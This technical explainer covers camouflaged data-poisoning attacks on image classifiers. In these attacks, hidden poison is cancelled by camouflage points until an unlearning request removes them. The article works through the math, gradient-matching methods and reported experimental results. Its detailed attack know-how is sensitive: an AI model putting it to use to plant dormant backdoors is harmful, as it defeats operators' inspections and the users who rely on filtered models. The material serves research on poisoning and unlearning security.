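# Camouflaged poisoning attacks that activate when planted training data is deleted

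## How deleting training data can activate an attack

A camouflaged poisoning attack on a machine-learning model takes effect when the model's operator deletes some of its training data. The attacker contributes two sets of examples before training. Poison points train a particular error into the model, and camouflage points cancel their effect, so the finished model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the operator to delete the camouflage points, much as anyone might ask a company to delete their photographs. Once the operator deletes them and updates the model, nothing offsets the remaining poison points, and the error appears.

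Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) introduced and named the attack in *Hidden Poison*. Like most researchers who have studied it since, they attacked image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

### Poisoning, backdoors and unlearning

A classifier learns from training data, a large collection of examples that each pair an input with a label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit those labels well. Anyone who supplies examples therefore has some influence over the classifier's behaviour. Operators often collect examples from users or the public web, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

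Exploiting this is called data poisoning. The crudest form worsens the model's predictions overall, and operators can usually detect it because ordinary performance measures drop. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified input and classify everything else correctly. On a test set of 10,000 images, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the operator has no particular reason to include the attacker's image in the test set.

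A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns a label chosen by the attacker to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the first such attack, BadNets (2017), the researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. The trained model then gave that label to any image with the patch. A backdoor works on any input the attacker can alter, while targeted poisoning works on an image the attacker doesn't need to alter.

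A patched photograph of a dog labelled "airplane" looks wrong to anyone who checks it. In a clean-label example, the attacker changes the pixels slightly and leaves the true label in place, so the label looks correct to a human checker. NIST considers this the more realistic threat because attackers can often submit examples but not control how they are labelled, though clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work. Di and colleagues require both their poison points and their camouflage points to be clean-label, though they admit that whether a label looks correct is a matter of judgement.

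The attack also relies on machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Operators want it mainly because privacy laws give people a right to have their data erased. Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model on the remaining data. The well-known SISA scheme splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so the operator only has to retrain the sub-models whose shards contained deleted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to imitate retraining with less computation.

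How close does the imitation have to be? One rigorous answer, which Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) use in *Hard to Forget*, compares probabilities, since training involves chance and can end in different models. Write $U$ for the model after unlearning and $R$ for a model retrained without the deleted example. For every set $T$ of possible models, the method must satisfy

$$P(U \in T) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(R \in T) + \delta,$$

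and the same inequality with $U$ and $R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Small positive values allow a small difference. Many approximate methods for neural networks come with no such guarantee. Operators of large language models have little choice but to approximate, because exact unlearning is computationally infeasible at that scale, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

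Exact and approximate deletion methods are both meant to produce the model that would result from retraining on the remaining data. The attacker makes sure that the remaining data are poisoned, so an operator who carries out the deletion faithfully ends up with a model that makes the planted error.

### The four steps

Di and colleagues describe the attack as an exchange between an attacker and a victim, who trains and operates the model.

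1. The attacker adds a small set of poison points, $S_{po}$, and a small set of camouflage points, $S_{ca}$, to the clean training data, $S_{cl}$.
2. The victim trains a model on all of it.
3. The attacker asks the victim to unlearn $S_{ca}$.
4. The victim complies and produces a new model. In most of the paper's experiments this means retraining from scratch on what is left.

The three relevant training sets are the clean set $S_{cl}$, the clean-plus-poison set $S_{cp} = S_{cl} + S_{po}$, and the full set $S_{cpc} = S_{cl} + S_{po} + S_{ca}$, where a plus sign means pooling the data. The attacker chooses an image $x_{tar}$ with correct label $y_{tar}$ and wants the model to give it the wrong label $y_{adv}$. If the attack works, the models trained on these sets should behave as follows.

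| Training set | Contents | When the victim trains on it | Label given to $x_{tar}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{cl}$ | Clean data only | Never | $y_{tar}$ (correct) |
| $S_{cpc}$ | Clean data, poison and camouflage | Step 2 | $y_{tar}$ (correct) |
| $S_{cp}$ | Clean data and poison | Step 4 | $y_{adv}$ (planted error) |

All three models should be about equally accurate on ordinary images. The victim never trains on the clean data $S_{cl}$ alone, but a model trained that way is the baseline. In the dormant phase, between training and deletion, the victim's model should be hard to distinguish from this baseline.

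The attacker has to ask the victim to delete only the camouflage, which turns the full training set into the poisoned one. If the victim deleted everything the attacker had contributed, $S_{cl}$ would remain and there would be no attack.

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls the same procedure a "preconditioned unlearning attack", because the attacker must prepare the training data in advance. It calls the camouflage points "mitigation data".

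### What the attacker gains

To illustrate a motive for the attack, Di and colleagues imagine a social media platform that uses a classifier to sort posted images into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker has a compromising picture of a politician, which the filter should block. The attacker plants poison points that would make the filter pass this picture, along with camouflage points that keep it blocked. Shortly before an election, the attacker asks the platform to delete the camouflage points. The updated filter classifies the picture as safe, and the picture circulates when it could badly hurt the politician's chances. An attacker targeting a film star might instead request the deletion a week before a film's release.

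Camouflage lets the attacker choose roughly when the error takes effect, though the platform still decides how quickly it processes deletion requests. In ordinary poisoning, the error takes effect as soon as the operator trains and deploys the model, and the attacker has little influence over that date. The attacker also needs to have the picture before training begins, because the poison points are made for that specific picture. The scenario here is invented, and the paper's experiments used standard research image datasets rather than a working moderation system.

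The attacker also benefits because the model can pass an inspection before release. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a provider that gathers data from its users, trains a model, measures its performance and checks it for signs of poisoning. If the model passes, the provider releases it and starts accepting deletion requests. An ordinary backdoor is already active during these checks, while a camouflaged one is mostly suppressed. The process includes no second check after a deletion.

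Attackers had already put much effort into making poisoned images look innocent. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, point out that a defender may still find the backdoor by studying the model's behaviour, because the backdoor usually works right after training. Attackers add camouflage points to hide that behaviour.

### Two conditions for success

An attack of this kind has to meet two conditions. Before the deletion, the model must behave normally on all inputs, including the attacker's chosen ones; otherwise the attack is conventional poisoning. After the deletion, the planted error must appear while the model still handles ordinary inputs well. If the error does not appear, the deletion request does no harm.

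For targeted poisoning, Di and colleagues score poisoning and camouflaging separately in each trial. Poisoning succeeds if the model trained on $S_{cp}$ gives the target image the label $y_{adv}$. Camouflaging succeeds if the model trained on $S_{cpc}$ gives it the correct label $y_{tar}$, and they score this only in trials where poisoning succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of all trials in which both succeed, which is the product of the two published percentages. In one experiment on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, poisoning succeeded in 40% of the five trials and camouflaging in 50% of those, so the overall success rate was 20%, or one trial.

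For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. A conventional attacker wants this rate to be high from the start. In a camouflaged attack, the goal is to keep it as low as possible until the deletion and high afterwards, according to *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024). The companion measure is clean accuracy, which many papers call benign accuracy. It is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it should hardly change at any stage.

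Zhao and colleagues planted a clean-label backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small images in ten classes. With SISA as the deletion method, the attack success rate rose from 8.9% before deletion to 89.0% after it, while clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.8%. These results meet both conditions fairly well, although the 8.9% suggests that the backdoor has some effect even while dormant. A clean model with the same accuracy would misclassify about 8.6% of images, and if those mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong labels, any one label would receive only about 1% of images. The comparison is rough, since the trigger may itself disturb the image a little.

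With an approximate method that adjusts the parameters to undo the deleted examples' influence, the attack success rate rose similarly, from 12.7% to 87.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.2%. An operator would notice this ten-point drop but might not suspect an attack, because Zhao and colleagues saw comparable damage when they used the same budget to delete clean examples.

The camouflage ratio is the number of camouflage points divided by the number of poison points. Zhao and colleagues used a ratio of 3 in their main experiments, and Alam and colleagues used a ratio of 5. Huang and colleagues report that a ratio of 0.25, or one camouflage point for every four poison points, was enough. At a higher ratio, the attacker has to plant more data for the same amount of poison, and usually has to request the deletion of more points.

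### Where the idea came from

The first attack to combine poisoning with unlearning aimed to waste the operator's computing time. Marchant and colleagues studied a method that answers most deletion requests with a quick approximate update. The method tracks an upper bound on the error these updates accumulate, and when the bound passes a threshold, it retrains the model from scratch, which takes roughly a thousand times longer than an update. They made training examples whose deletion raises the bound quickly. In a test on handwritten 3s and 8s, the attack cut the number of deletion requests the system could handle before retraining from about 132 to about eight. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by between 67% and 94%, while the models' accuracy stayed practically the same. The effect resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website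 with requests to exhaust its resources.

Di and colleagues credit this work as their motivation, but their attack aims to cause a wrong prediction rather than slow down deletion. In the slow-down attack, the attacker asks for the poisoned examples to be removed, and the harm is the time this takes. The camouflaged attack leaves the poison in the training data, and the attacker asks for the removal of other examples that had kept the poison from taking effect.

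Di and colleagues presented the idea at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022 and at the main conference in 2023. Their experiments covered only targeted poisoning and left open whether the same method could hide a backdoor. Later researchers showed that it could, and *BadFU* (2025) extended the method to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model. All of these attacks work only if the answer is yes to a question Di and colleagues posed to their field: "Can one nullify a data poisoning attack by only adding points?"

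## How some training points cancel the effect of others

Di and colleagues show that, for one simple kind of training, an attacker can exactly cancel the effect of poisoning by adding more points. For the training methods that operators normally use, the cancellation is only approximate, and an attacker has to test whether it is good enough.

### The exact case

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. For an input $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ computes a score $f(x,\theta)$, and the sign of the score is its prediction. Training also needs a loss, a number that grows as the score fits the label $y$ less well. It searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss over the training data. The linear loss is about as simple as a loss can be:

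$$\ell(f(x,\theta), y) = -y\,f(x,\theta).$$

Suppose the attacker has planted poison points $(x_i, y_i)$. For each of them, the attacker now adds a camouflage point with the same input and the opposite label, $(x_i, -y_i)$. Together the two sets contribute

$$\sum_i \big[-y_i f(x_i,\theta) - (-y_i) f(x_i,\theta)\big] = 0.$$

The camouflage terms cancel the poison terms at every value of $\theta$, so the total loss on the full training set $S_{cpc}$ equals the total loss on the clean set $S_{cl}$. The gradients are also equal. (The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, that training uses to adjust the model.) Training on the full set is therefore equivalent to training on clean data. Once the operator deletes the camouflage points, the full poison terms return to the loss.

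The argument works for any scoring function $f$ and any choice of poison points, but it depends heavily on the loss. If $\ell_{+}(v)$ and $\ell_{-}(v)$ are the losses of a score $v$ under the two labels, an input that appears once with each label adds $\ell_{+}(v) + \ell_{-}(v)$ to the total loss. The pair has no effect on training if this sum is the same for every $v$. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015), which studies accidental mislabelling, proves that the only convex losses with this property are straight lines. Convex losses are bowl-shaped or straight, which makes them easy to minimise.

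A model can lower the linear loss without limit by making its scores larger, so training has to include a penalty on large parameters, known as regularisation. For a classifier whose score is the dot product $\theta \cdot x$, van Rooyen and colleagues show that the best parameters are then the average of $y\,x$ over the training data, times a positive constant that doesn't change the sign of any score.

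### A worked example

That classifier is simple enough to train by hand. In this example, each input is a pair of numbers. Training multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results. To classify a new input, the classifier takes the input's dot product with that sum.

Suppose the clean data add up to $(10, 2)$ and the attacker's target is $(1, -3)$, whose correct label is $+1$. The target's score is $10 \times 1 + 2 \times (-3) = 4$, so the clean classifier classifies it correctly.

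The attacker adds five poison points, each equal to $(0, 1)$ with the label $+1$. Each one lowers the target's score by 3. The sum becomes $(10, 7)$ and the target's score falls to $10 - 21 = -11$, so the classifier now labels the target $-1$. The poison points don't resemble the target, and their labels look correct because the clean classifier gives $(0, 1)$ a score of 2. Many other inputs keep their predictions. For example, the score of $(1, -1)$ drops from 8 to 3 but stays positive.

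Five camouflage points, each equal to $(0, 1)$ with the label $-1$, bring the sum back to $(10, 2)$ and the target's score back to 4. If the operator then deletes $k$ of them, the sum is $(10, 2+k)$ and the score is

$$10 - 3(2 + k) = 4 - 3k.$$

| Camouflage points deleted | Target's score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $+1$ (correct) |
| 1 | 1 | $+1$ (correct) |
| 2 | −2 | $-1$ (planted error) |
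| 3 | −5 | $-1$ (planted error) |
| 4 | −8 | $-1$ (planted error) |
| 5 | −11 | $-1$ (planted error) |

The prediction flips at the second deletion. The attacker doesn't need the other three, although they make the error more secure.

### Hinge loss

Operators rarely train with the linear loss. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard type of classifier, uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y v)$, which is zero once the score has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. For an input that appears with both labels, the two losses add up to

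$$\max(0, 1 - v) + \max(0, 1 + v) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } |v| \le 1,\\ 1 + |v| & \text{if } |v| > 1.\end{cases}$$

The two points cancel exactly as long as the model's score for that input is between $-1$ and $1$. Outside that range, only one point's loss still has a slope, and training on that point pulls the score back towards the range.

Strong regularisation keeps all the scores small. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain strength, the hinge loss and the linear loss produce the same classifier. With almost no regularisation, the two classifiers can differ greatly. In one test on a small artificial dataset built to be difficult, they flipped each training label with 40% probability. The classifier trained with hinge loss then misclassified 42% of cases on average, while the one trained with linear loss misclassified none. Random flips across a whole dataset are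 a harsher test than a few planted pairs, but the hinge loss fails for the same reason in both.

### Neural networks

Neural networks that classify images usually train with cross-entropy loss. In the two-class case this is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yv})$, and the slopes of a flipped pair add up to $\tanh(v/2)$. The pair therefore cancels only when $v = 0$, where the model gives both classes equal probability. At any other value, the pair pulls the prediction towards fifty-fifty. A clean model is usually confident about a correctly labelled poison image, so adding the image with both labels makes the model less confident.

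An attacker facing such a model can still look for other camouflage points. What would they have to do? Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) give a general condition in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, a study of attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Added data can make training settle at a chosen set of parameters only if the gradients of the added data cancel those of the existing data at that point. Suppose the attacker wants to restore the clean model's parameters, $\theta_{cl}$. The gradients of the clean data already sum to zero there, assuming training ran to completion, so the camouflage only has to offset the poison:

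$$\sum_{S_{ca}} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_{cl}) = -\sum_{S_{po}} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_{cl}).$$

This condition is much weaker than cancellation at every parameter value, and it lets the attacker use images other than copies of the poison. For example, Zhao and colleagues optimise their camouflage so that its gradient is as close as possible to opposite the trigger's.

Even so, the attacker may not be able to meet the condition. For least-squares regression, which predicts a number by minimising squared errors, Lu and colleagues found that any share of added points can be enough if the attacker is free to use extreme values. For logistic regression, some parameters can be reached only if the added points make up a minimum share of the data, because each point has a limited pull in the required direction. For neural networks, meeting this threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient.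 Camouflage images must also look ordinary, which further limits the attacker's choice. However, the attacker doesn't need to reproduce the clean model's parameters, because the camouflaged model only has to classify the target correctly and behave normally elsewhere.

The order of training can also keep a poison point and its camouflage from cancelling fully. Neural networks train on small batches of examples and update their parameters after each batch, so the gradients of the two points are often computed at different parameter values. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) separates the final parameters into two sums. The first contains only gradients taken at the starting parameters, so opposite gradients cancel regardless of the order of the data. The second contains second-derivative terms that build on one another and depend on the order, and there is no general reason for these to cancel.

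### Deleting several points at once

In the worked example, each deletion lowers the score by the same amount. That regularity is also special to the linear loss. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, analysed ordinary linear regression, where the loss is the squared error. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of a point, deleting all of them changes a prediction by

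$$\frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - c\,h}$$

times as much as deleting one. Here $h$ is the leverage of the point, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a single copy's label affects the model's prediction at that point. With five copies and a leverage of 0.05, deleting them all has about 6.3 times the effect of deleting one, compared with exactly five times in the worked example. Later deletions do more than earlier ones, so an operator who looked at the model halfway through would see less than half the eventual change.

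The departures can be much larger for neural networks. People often predict the effect of deleting a group of examples by estimating the effect of each one separately and adding up the results. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared this method with actual retraining for six combinations of dataset and model. The rankings agreed strongly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but hardly at all on the harder combinations. Adding a term for interactions between pairs of examples improved the rank correlation by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues deliberately picked groups of similar examples, where simple addition tends to fail, so it would probably do better on random groups. But camouflage points may well be similar to one another too, since they all serve one purpose. An attacker who wants to predict the effect of deleting them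 would do better to train a surrogate model and test the deletion on it.

### Why flipped copies are easy to find

Label flipping also has practical weaknesses. It needs a two-class problem, because with more than two classes no label is the opposite of another. The camouflage points carry wrong labels, which a human checker may notice. Every poison image also appears in the data twice, once with each label. Di and colleagues point out that an operator can defend against the attack by removing all images that have both labels.

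A filter that removes both the poison and the camouflage ends the attack. If a checker removes only the visibly mislabelled camouflage images, the poison images stay in the training set because their labels look correct. The model then learns the planted error as soon as it is trained, though not at a time the attacker chose.

An attacker who only cares about one target can use camouflage other than flipped copies. In the worked example, the attacker could add three points equal to $(2, -1)$ with the label $+1$. The clean classifier gives this input a score of 18, so the label looks correct, and no input appears with two labels. Each point adds 5 to the target's score, which brings it from $-11$ back to 4. The sum of the data is now $(16, 4)$ instead of $(10, 2)$, so the classifier differs from the clean one, but it labels the target correctly. Gradient matching, Di and colleagues' main method,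 does something similar with images. It slightly alters correctly labelled pictures so that training on them pushes the target towards its correct label.

### The test with animals and machines

Di and colleagues tried both kinds of camouflage on a linear SVM, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values. They grouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals (six classes) and machines (four). The poison was 0.2% of the training data, or about 100 of 50,000 images. They let each pixel change by at most 8 in one set of runs and 16 in another, on a scale from 0 to 255. They ran ten trials for each setting, each with a different random seed to select the target and the images to alter.

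| Camouflage method | Pixel limit | Camouflage, as share of data | Poisoning success | Camouflaging success, where poisoning succeeded | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 8 | 0.2% | 70% | 71.5% | 50% |
| Label flipping | 16 | 0.2% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 0.4% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 0.4% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The last column is the overall success rate, rounded to whole trials. Di and colleagues describe the attack's efficacy as "more than 70% in most of the experiments", which overstates it by that measure. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 81.63% for the clean model to averages between 81.60% and 81.74% for the poisoned and camouflaged ones.

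With both methods, the higher pixel limit made the poison more reliable and the camouflage less reliable. For label flipping, this shows how far cancellation under the hinge loss can be from exact. If it had been exact, the camouflaged model would have matched the clean one, and camouflaging would have failed only on targets that the clean model already misclassified. A model with this accuracy misclassifies about 18% of images, or roughly two targets in ten, but label flipping failed on six in ten at the higher limit.

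Gradient matching did better than label flipping at both limits, but it used twice as many camouflage points (a camouflage ratio of 2 rather than 1). The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the larger budget. With ten trials per setting, the gap between four successes and seven could also be due to chance. The original question was about only adding points, but for convenience Di and colleagues altered images already in the training set. They didn't expect this to change the results qualitatively.

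## Hiding the misclassification of one chosen input

An attacker can't cancel poison by flipping labels when there are ten classes and the loss is cross-entropy. Di and colleagues therefore make both the poison and the camouflage by slightly altering correctly labelled pictures, searching for the right pixel changes for each set.

### Two nested problems

Write $\Delta$ for the pixel changes the attacker makes to the poison images, none of them larger than a fixed limit. The victim's training then ends at parameters that depend on those changes, $\theta(\Delta)$. The attacker wants the $\Delta$ that gives the target the lowest loss under the wrong label:

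$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x_{tar},\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{adv}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_{cp}}\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is zero for every clean image. The expression on the left is the attacker's objective, and the one on the right is the victim's training. This is a bilevel problem because the training problem is nested inside the attacker's.

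The camouflage images pose a second problem of the same form. The poison is now fixed, the victim trains on the full set $S_{cpc}$, and the attacker wants the correct label back:

$$\min_{\Delta'}\ \ell\big(f(x_{tar},\theta(\Delta')),\,y_{tar}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta')\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in S_{cpc}}\ell\big(f(x_j+\Delta'_j,\theta),\,y_j\big).$$

Both objectives include only the model's prediction for the target, so neither requires the model to classify other images as a clean model would. To keep those classifications the same, the attacker relies on planting few images and changing them only slightly.

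Neither problem has a practical direct solution for a deep network. The pixels affect the target's loss only through the whole training run, so calculating the effect of one pixel requires differentiating through every parameter update the victim makes. An earlier method, MetaPoison, followed only a few updates at a time but averaged over 24 networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that MetaPoison needed 8,893 passes through the training data, or about 220 full training runs of the length they used. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they estimated that it would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

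### Matching gradients

If labels didn't matter, the attacker could simply add the target to the training data with the label $y_{adv}$. Whenever training reached that image, its gradient would push the model towards the planted error. A checker would see the wrong label, though. Geiping and colleagues reproduce the push without the picture. They take correctly labelled images of the class $y_{adv}$ and alter them until training on them has a similar effect on the parameters. Ideally the $P$ altered images would satisfy

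$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_{tar},\theta),y_{adv}\big)\approx\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

at every $\theta$ that training passes through. That is too much to ask, partly because gradients change greatly in size as training proceeds. So the method matches only the direction, and only at one fixed set of parameters. Call the gradient on the left $g_{tar}$ and the sum of the planted images' gradients $g_{po}$. The attacker minimises the cosine loss

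$$\phi(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{tar},\,g_{po}\rangle}{\lVert g_{tar}\rVert\,\lVert g_{po}\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The search begins with random pixel changes. At each step the attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, adjusts the pixels to lower it, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Repeating the search from several random starts helps, and the attacker keeps the result with the lowest loss. The method takes little compute because each step involves only the target, the planted images and one trained network.

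Why should matching the direction be enough? Suppose the victim takes a training step of size $\alpha$ against a gradient $g$, at an angle $\gamma$ to $g_{tar}$. The target's loss under the wrong label then changes by roughly

$$-\alpha\,\lVert g_{tar}\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\gamma.$$

If the angle stays below 90 degrees and the steps are small enough, every step that fits the training data also moves the target closer to the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this. Their strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, although the attacker aligned them at only one point. They checked this assumption on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. In the poisoned network the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean one it turned negative after an early phase.

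When used for poisoning alone, the method succeeded in 90% of ResNet-18 trainings, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and each pixel changed by at most 16. The test covered ten targets, with eight victim models retrained for each.

### Why the camouflage starts from a poisoned model

Di and colleagues compute the poison on $\theta_{cl}$, a network trained on clean data, and the camouflage on $\theta_{cp}$, a network trained on the clean data plus the finished poison. The camouflage images come from the target's own class, and their gradient must match the target's gradient computed with its correct label.

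An example with invented probabilities shows why. One of their CIFAR-10 targets was a deer that the attacker wanted the model to call a bird. Under cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to each class score is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the label. Suppose the clean network gives the picture a probability of 0.98 for deer, 0.015 for horse and 0.005 for bird, and the poisoned network gives 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95.

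| Network | Label used | Slope for deer | Slope for horse | Slope for bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Bird | 0.98 | 0.015 | −0.995 |
| Clean | Deer | −0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Poisoned | Deer | −0.96 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Training raises scores with negative slopes and lowers those with positive ones, so the gradient in the top row raises bird and lowers deer, as the poison should. The middle row shows the gradient the attacker would get by computing the camouflage on the clean network. That network already classifies the deer correctly, so the gradient is small, and most of it separates deer from horse. Because the cosine loss ignores the gradient's size, the attacker would still match it, and the camouflage would mainly lower horse instead of bird. On the poisoned network, the same label gives a large gradient that raises deer and lowers bird, which reverses the poison's effect.

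The attacker must therefore train a clean network, make the poison, train a poisoned network and make the camouflage, in that order. The poison images influence the search for camouflage only through $\theta_{cp}$, so the camouflage is fitted to one poisoned network but has to work on others that the victim trains later.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Di and colleagues tested six architectures with 0.6% poison and 0.6% camouflage, or about 300 images each, and a pixel limit of 16. VGG and ResNet are families of image networks whose numbers count the layers, and MobileNetV2 is a compact design for mobile devices. The victim retrained from scratch in every trial. (Di and colleagues also tried one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning.)

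| Architecture | Poisoning success | Camouflaging success, where poisoning succeeded | Both succeeded | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, camouflaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% | 81.0% | 84.6% |
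| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% | 82.8% | 85.5% |

Multiplying the poisoning success rate by the camouflaging success rate gives an overall rate of 100% × 80% = 80% for VGG-11 and 80% × 25% = 20% for ResNet-50, so the poisoning rate alone can make the attack on ResNet-50 look more dependable than it is. Di and colleagues write that camouflaging succeeded at least 70% of the time for the first four architectures, but their detailed results give 50% for ResNet-34.

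Each row covers five trials, so 80% means four successes and 20% means one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72% for one success in five, and from about 28% to 99% for four. These data therefore can't show that the attack works better on VGG-11 than on ResNet-50. Pooling the rows is more informative, though all six architectures were tested on the same five targets. Poisoning succeeded in 24 of 30 trials and camouflaging in 14 of those 24, so camouflaging was the less reliable step.

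The camouflaged ResNet-50 was 3.6 points more accurate than the clean one. Altering 1.2% of the images is unlikely to have caused the improvement, and accuracy probably varied that much from one training run to the next. If so, an operator would struggle to spot the attack from accuracy alone, but the comparison is also too noisy to reveal a small loss of accuracy caused by the attack.

As in the test with the linear classifier, the planted images replaced their originals. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, say an attack is notably easier when it replaces images than when it adds them, because replacement also removes clean images that would have counteracted the poison. An attacker who can only add new images might get somewhat worse results than those in the table.

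### Imagenette and Imagewoof

The attack needed far more planted data on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two sets of larger photographs with about 9,000 training images each. Imagenette's classes, such as chainsaws and parachutes, are easy to tell apart, while Imagewoof's are ten breeds of dog. Di and colleagues used 6.3% poison and 6.3% camouflage on Imagenette and 6.6% of each on Imagewoof, so they altered about 13% of the training data in each set.

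On Imagenette with VGG-16, poisoning succeeded in 25% of trials and camouflaging in all of those, for an overall rate of 25%, compared with the 20% given earlier for ResNet-18. On Imagewoof with ResNet-18, poisoning succeeded in 50% of trials and camouflaging in 75% of those, or about 38% overall. Di and colleagues report five seeds for these experiments, but five trials can't produce a rate of 25%, so some of the figures must come from a different number of trials.

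The changes are also more concentrated than their share of the whole dataset suggests, because all the poison images belong to the class $y_{adv}$ and all the camouflage images to the target's class. On Imagenette, each set contains about 600 images and a class has roughly 950, so the attacker altered nearly two thirds of both classes. On CIFAR-10, each set is 0.6% of the dataset, or 300 images, which is 6% of a class of 5,000. The models' accuracy on the larger photographs fluctuated by up to seven points, which Di and colleagues attribute to the size of the change. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect could notice the fluctuation during the dormant phase.

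### What changes the outcome

The balance between poison and camouflage has a visible effect. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with six trials per row.

| Poison | Camouflage | Camouflage ratio | Poisoning success | Camouflaging success, where poisoning succeeded | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 83% | 80% | 67% |
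| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 83% | 40% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 1% | 0.67 | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 2 | 33% | 50% | 17% |

The attack did best when there was at least as much camouflage as poison, and enough poison to cause the misclassification. Raising the poison from 1% to 1.5% produced no more poisoning successes, but camouflaging successes fell from four to one. In a separate test with 2% poison, 1% camouflage and five trials per setting, the poison worked every time, but the camouflage worked only once at a pixel limit of 16 and twice at a limit of 8. Stronger poison was also harder to hide in the tests on the linear classifier. These results weaken Di and colleagues' argument that better poisoning methods will make the whole attack more effective, since better poison helps only if the camouflage improves too.

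Using half of the planted data as camouflage didn't weaken the poison in these tests. Poisoning succeeded in five of six trials both with 1% poison and 1% camouflage and with 2% poison and no camouflage.

A victim who scrapes images from the web may miss some of the planted ones. To simulate this, Di and colleagues randomly removed equal shares of the poison and the camouflage. When 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the images were missing, the overall success rates were 60%, 20%, 80%, 80% and 20%. With only five trials at each level, these swings mainly reflect noise. Removing equal shares also keeps the ratio of camouflage to poison the same. If a victim happened to miss mostly camouflage images, the error would be active from the start.

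Many operators train on randomly flipped, shifted or rotated copies of their images, a practice known as data augmentation, which can disturb a carefully tuned pixel pattern. Geiping and colleagues saw poisoning fall from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used augmentation and the attacker ignored it. It recovered to 91% when the attacker applied similar changes during the search. Di and colleagues tested the camouflaged attack with and without augmentation:

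| Augmentation by the victim | Poisoning success | Camouflaging success, where poisoning succeeded | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Random flips | 86% | 33% | 28% |
| Random flips and small rotations | 60% | 100% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that augmentation makes poisoning harder and camouflaging easier. The trend fits the pattern that weaker poison is easier to hide, but they report only five seeds per row, and five trials can't produce a rate of 86%.

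The top row is also the best evidence of how much the results depend on the choice of seeds. Its success rate was 20%, compared with overall rates of 80% and 67% in two of the tests above that used the same architecture, budgets and pixel limit. Changing the seeds changes the targets and classes, some of which are much harder than others.

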